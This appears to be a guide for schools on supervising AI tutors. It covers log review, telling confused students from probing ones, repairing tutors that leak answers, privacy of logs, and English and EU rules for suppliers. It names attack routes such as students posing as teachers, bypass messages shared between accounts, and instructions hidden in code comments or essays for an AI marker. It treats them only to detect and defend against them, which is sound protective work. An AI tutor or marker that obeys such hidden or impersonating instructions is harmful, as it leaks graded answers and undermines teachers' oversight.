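
Nobody has time to read every conversation. Securly's later figures work out to about 12 conversations per student over 138 days, 22% of which included a deflection. At that rate, 1,000 students would produce about 2,500 deflected conversations, or 18 a day, and over 90% would be about schoolwork. The same students would produce about 245 safety flags, or fewer than two a day. The true number of flags could be higher in a school with the additional product, but one person could probably still read them all.

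So a person should read every safety flag, while software can count the requests for answers and pick out unusual patterns.

| What the log shows | What it may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| One request for the answer, then an attempt at the problem | Ordinary help-seeking | None |
| Several requests, with no work after the hints | Confusion, or avoiding the work | The tutor tries an easier question; the teacher checks in if it continues |
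| A false claim to be a teacher, or questions about the tutor's instructions | Curiosity or probing | Check whether it worked |
| The same odd message from several accounts | A bypass that students are sharing | Repair the tutor that day |
| A full solution to a graded question | A leak, whoever caused it | Save the record and find out who else received it |
| A change to the settings that the teacher doesn't recognise | A stolen login | Lock the account and restore the settings |
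| A message about being hurt, or wanting to hurt someone | A child in danger, or a joke | A trained adult reads it at once |

The teachers in Yeo's study preferred accurate alerts to fast ones because false alarms would make them stop trusting the system. That makes sense for schoolwork, but waiting for more certainty could be dangerous in cases of self-harm, and Yeo says such urgent cases need timely alerts.

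In England, the same people handle such a case whether or not it involves an AI tutor. *Module 3 Developing the safe use of AI in education Transcript*, part of the government's training for schools, tells staff to follow the statutory guidance on keeping children safe either way.

### Telling confusion from probing

A single message rarely settles the question, so a reviewer needs to read the whole conversation, especially what the student did after each hint. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) sorts these responses into three types. A student accepts a hint by trying the suggested step or asking about it, resists it by ignoring it or demanding the answer, and bypasses it by rewording the request or engaging just enough to get a shortcut.

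The scheme is useful for sorting conversations, but not for deciding who is cheating. A confused student may also reword a question because she thinks the tutor misunderstood her. One of the Khanmigo students resisted by asking for the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again, which sounds more like discouragement than an attack.

The Arizona State study suggests that students who repeatedly ask for solutions are often confused. Its researchers divided the longer conversations into reactive ones, which tended to begin with a student who was stuck, and proactive ones, which tended to begin with a specific question. Students asked for the full solution more than once in 10.9% of reactive conversations but only 1.8% of proactive ones, and about 87% of the conversations with repeated requests were reactive. Part of this difference comes from the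 sorting itself, because the statistical model used solution requests, among other messages, to classify the conversations. Still, a rule that reported every student who asked twice would probably report many who were stuck.

Better signs of probing are messages that would make no sense from someone trying to solve the problem. A confused student has no reason to ask for the answer in code, claim to be a member of staff or try the same trick on five unrelated exercises. A confused student's messages usually change as the work changes, with a new error or a different wrong answer. Students can fake these changes, so a teacher who is still unsure after reading the log can ask the student to work through a similar problem in class.

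### Changing the tutor or speaking to the student

When a tutor gives away an answer, the school should normally repair the tutor first. Speaking to one student doesn't stop the next one from sending the same message. The person in charge can go through these steps:

1. Save the conversation and the versions of everything involved.
2. Send the same messages to a test copy of the tutor at least 20 times.
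3. Search the logs for similar messages and for replies that contain the same solution.
4. Make the repair, then test it with reworded attacks and with ordinary questions from students.
5. If the exercise was graded, decide what to do about the marks.
6. Send the details to the supplier, because other schools probably have the same weakness.

When the tutor leaks an answer to practice work, there is usually no need to punish the student. The teacher may still want to talk to a student who often gets answers this way, but about the work the student is avoiding. On a graded exercise, the teacher should first check whether the student did anything to get the answer. If the student asked an honest question and the tutor gave away the solution, the school or supplier is at fault, and a replacement question is fairer than a penalty.

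The school should always speak to a student who used someone else's login, looked up a classmate's details or planted text in shared notes. According to the Department for Education's standards, unauthorised access or changes to computer material can be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and this could include reprogramming a product. It would be absurd to threaten a 12-year-old with the Act for asking a tutor to skip the hints.

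### What logging costs in privacy

A log detailed enough to investigate an attack also contains children's mistakes, insults and secrets. Yeo warns that if monitoring is too intrusive, students may feel watched and hesitate to use the chatbot honestly. They could then withhold the disclosures that the monitoring is supposed to catch.

Removing names protects students' privacy less than it seems to. Securly says the data it processes contains no personally identifying information, but Klein describes two cases in which the company "unmasked" a student who had written about suicide, so that the district could act. Most parents would want that, though it also means someone can link the records back to a child. The school should decide in advance who may do so and why.

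Removing personal data from a log can also remove evidence of an attack. The university programming tutor in *Scaling CS1 Support with Compiler-Integrated Conversational AI* (2024) had 959 users, and the researchers deleted all comments from students' code before analysis because the comments might contain names or email addresses. This is sensible for research, but comments are an easy place to hide an instruction to the model, so a school investigating an attack would need the original log.

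One solution is to keep two records. The school restricts access to the full text and deletes it after a short time, for example once marks are final, unless an investigation is open. It can keep counts of requests, leaks and blocked messages for longer, without names.

Under the Department for Education's standards, products should similarly report how much personal or emotional information each student shares without directly disclosing what the student wrote. They should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and limit access to authorised staff. The standards also cite the ICO's code for children's data, under which a service should tell children clearly that it is monitoring them.

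Students should also know what happens after an alert. The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* says that if the filter picks up a disclosure about self-harm and the school judges the risk significant, the department may have to report it to the state's child protection authority.

### What England's standards expect from suppliers

The UK Department for Education published its standards in January 2025 and last updated them on January 19, 2026. They are guidance, mainly for suppliers. A supplier doesn't break the law merely by missing a standard, though some standards refer to legal duties, such as data protection.

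On security, the standards expect:

- robust protection against jailbreaking by users who want prohibited material
- measures against unauthorised changes that could reprogram the product
- different permission levels for different users
- strong passwords or other authentication
- safety testing of each new version or model before release

Filters should keep working throughout a conversation, in multiple languages and despite common misspellings. The product should also alert staff when someone gets or tries to get harmful content.

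The jailbreaking standard covers prohibited material, which may not include the answer to a homework question. The 2026 update added a separate section on cognitive development, which covers withholding answers. Under it, a product should by default start with hints, ask the learner to try the problem, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching from coaching to a mode that gives solutions more freely should involve some friction or require a teacher's approval. If a supplier put ChatGPT's "Show me the answer" button in a school tutor, it would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

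Exceptions are possible in specific cases, such as reviewing what a learner already knows, so the mastery rule could probably fit within the standards.

Under the standards, products should report how often students ask the system to do their thinking for them, and how often it does. This requirement is about learning, but it may also be the most useful one for security. If students ask a tutor for 200 solutions and it gives 10, its leak rate in real use is 5%, a figure that tests with simulated students cannot provide. Calculating the rate properly still requires a reliable judge of what counts as a solution. The supplier should also report results by student and exercise.

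The standards don't specify how many attacks a product may let through, how long a test conversation should last or how many honest questions a filter may block. A supplier can therefore call its protection robust after testing it with ten crude requests. The department and the University of Oxford are collecting practical examples of what the standards mean, according to the university's *Call for Submissions*, but these examples won't set a pass mark.

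### When the EU's rules will apply

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems meant to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Systems that evaluate learning outcomes count even if the results are only used to steer a student's learning. An automatic marker is therefore very likely to be high-risk, a tutor that keeps a mastery record may be, and a tutor that only gives hints probably isn't.

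The Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make the model err, which should cover an essay with hidden instructions to the marker. The system must also be resilient against "unauthorised third parties", though it is less clear how that phrase applies to a student with a valid login.

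These duties don't apply to educational systems until December 2, 2027. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A European school that buys a marking system this year should therefore put its security requirements in the contract.

### What to ask a supplier for

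Suppliers shouldn't rely on teachers to set rules for the AI. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), only 29.8% of the prompts that teachers wrote for classroom chatbots contained any restriction on the AI's behaviour, and 19.6% included an instruction not to give direct answers. The teachers knew that the product already had an instruction discouraging direct answers, so they could reasonably omit their own, but many classes therefore depend entirely on the supplier's default.

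| Ask for | What a good reply includes |
|---|---|
| Answer leakage under attack | Results for the product as sold, over at least 16 turns, with several kinds of attacker |
| Wrongly blocked messages | Rates for real students' questions, in each language the school uses |
| Marking or outside content, if the product handles either | Tests with false marking examples and with instructions hidden in files |
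| Changes of model | Notice before the change, and new results for the same tests |
| Alerts | A trial in which a named member of staff receives one, with the time it took |
| Logs | Full records that the school can export, with version numbers and a deletion date |
| Use of students' work | A written promise not to train on it without permission |

Some small suppliers won't have the leakage figures, but a school or district can ask for a test account and measure leakage itself, which is fairly cheap. A supplier that refuses the test is a poor choice for graded work.
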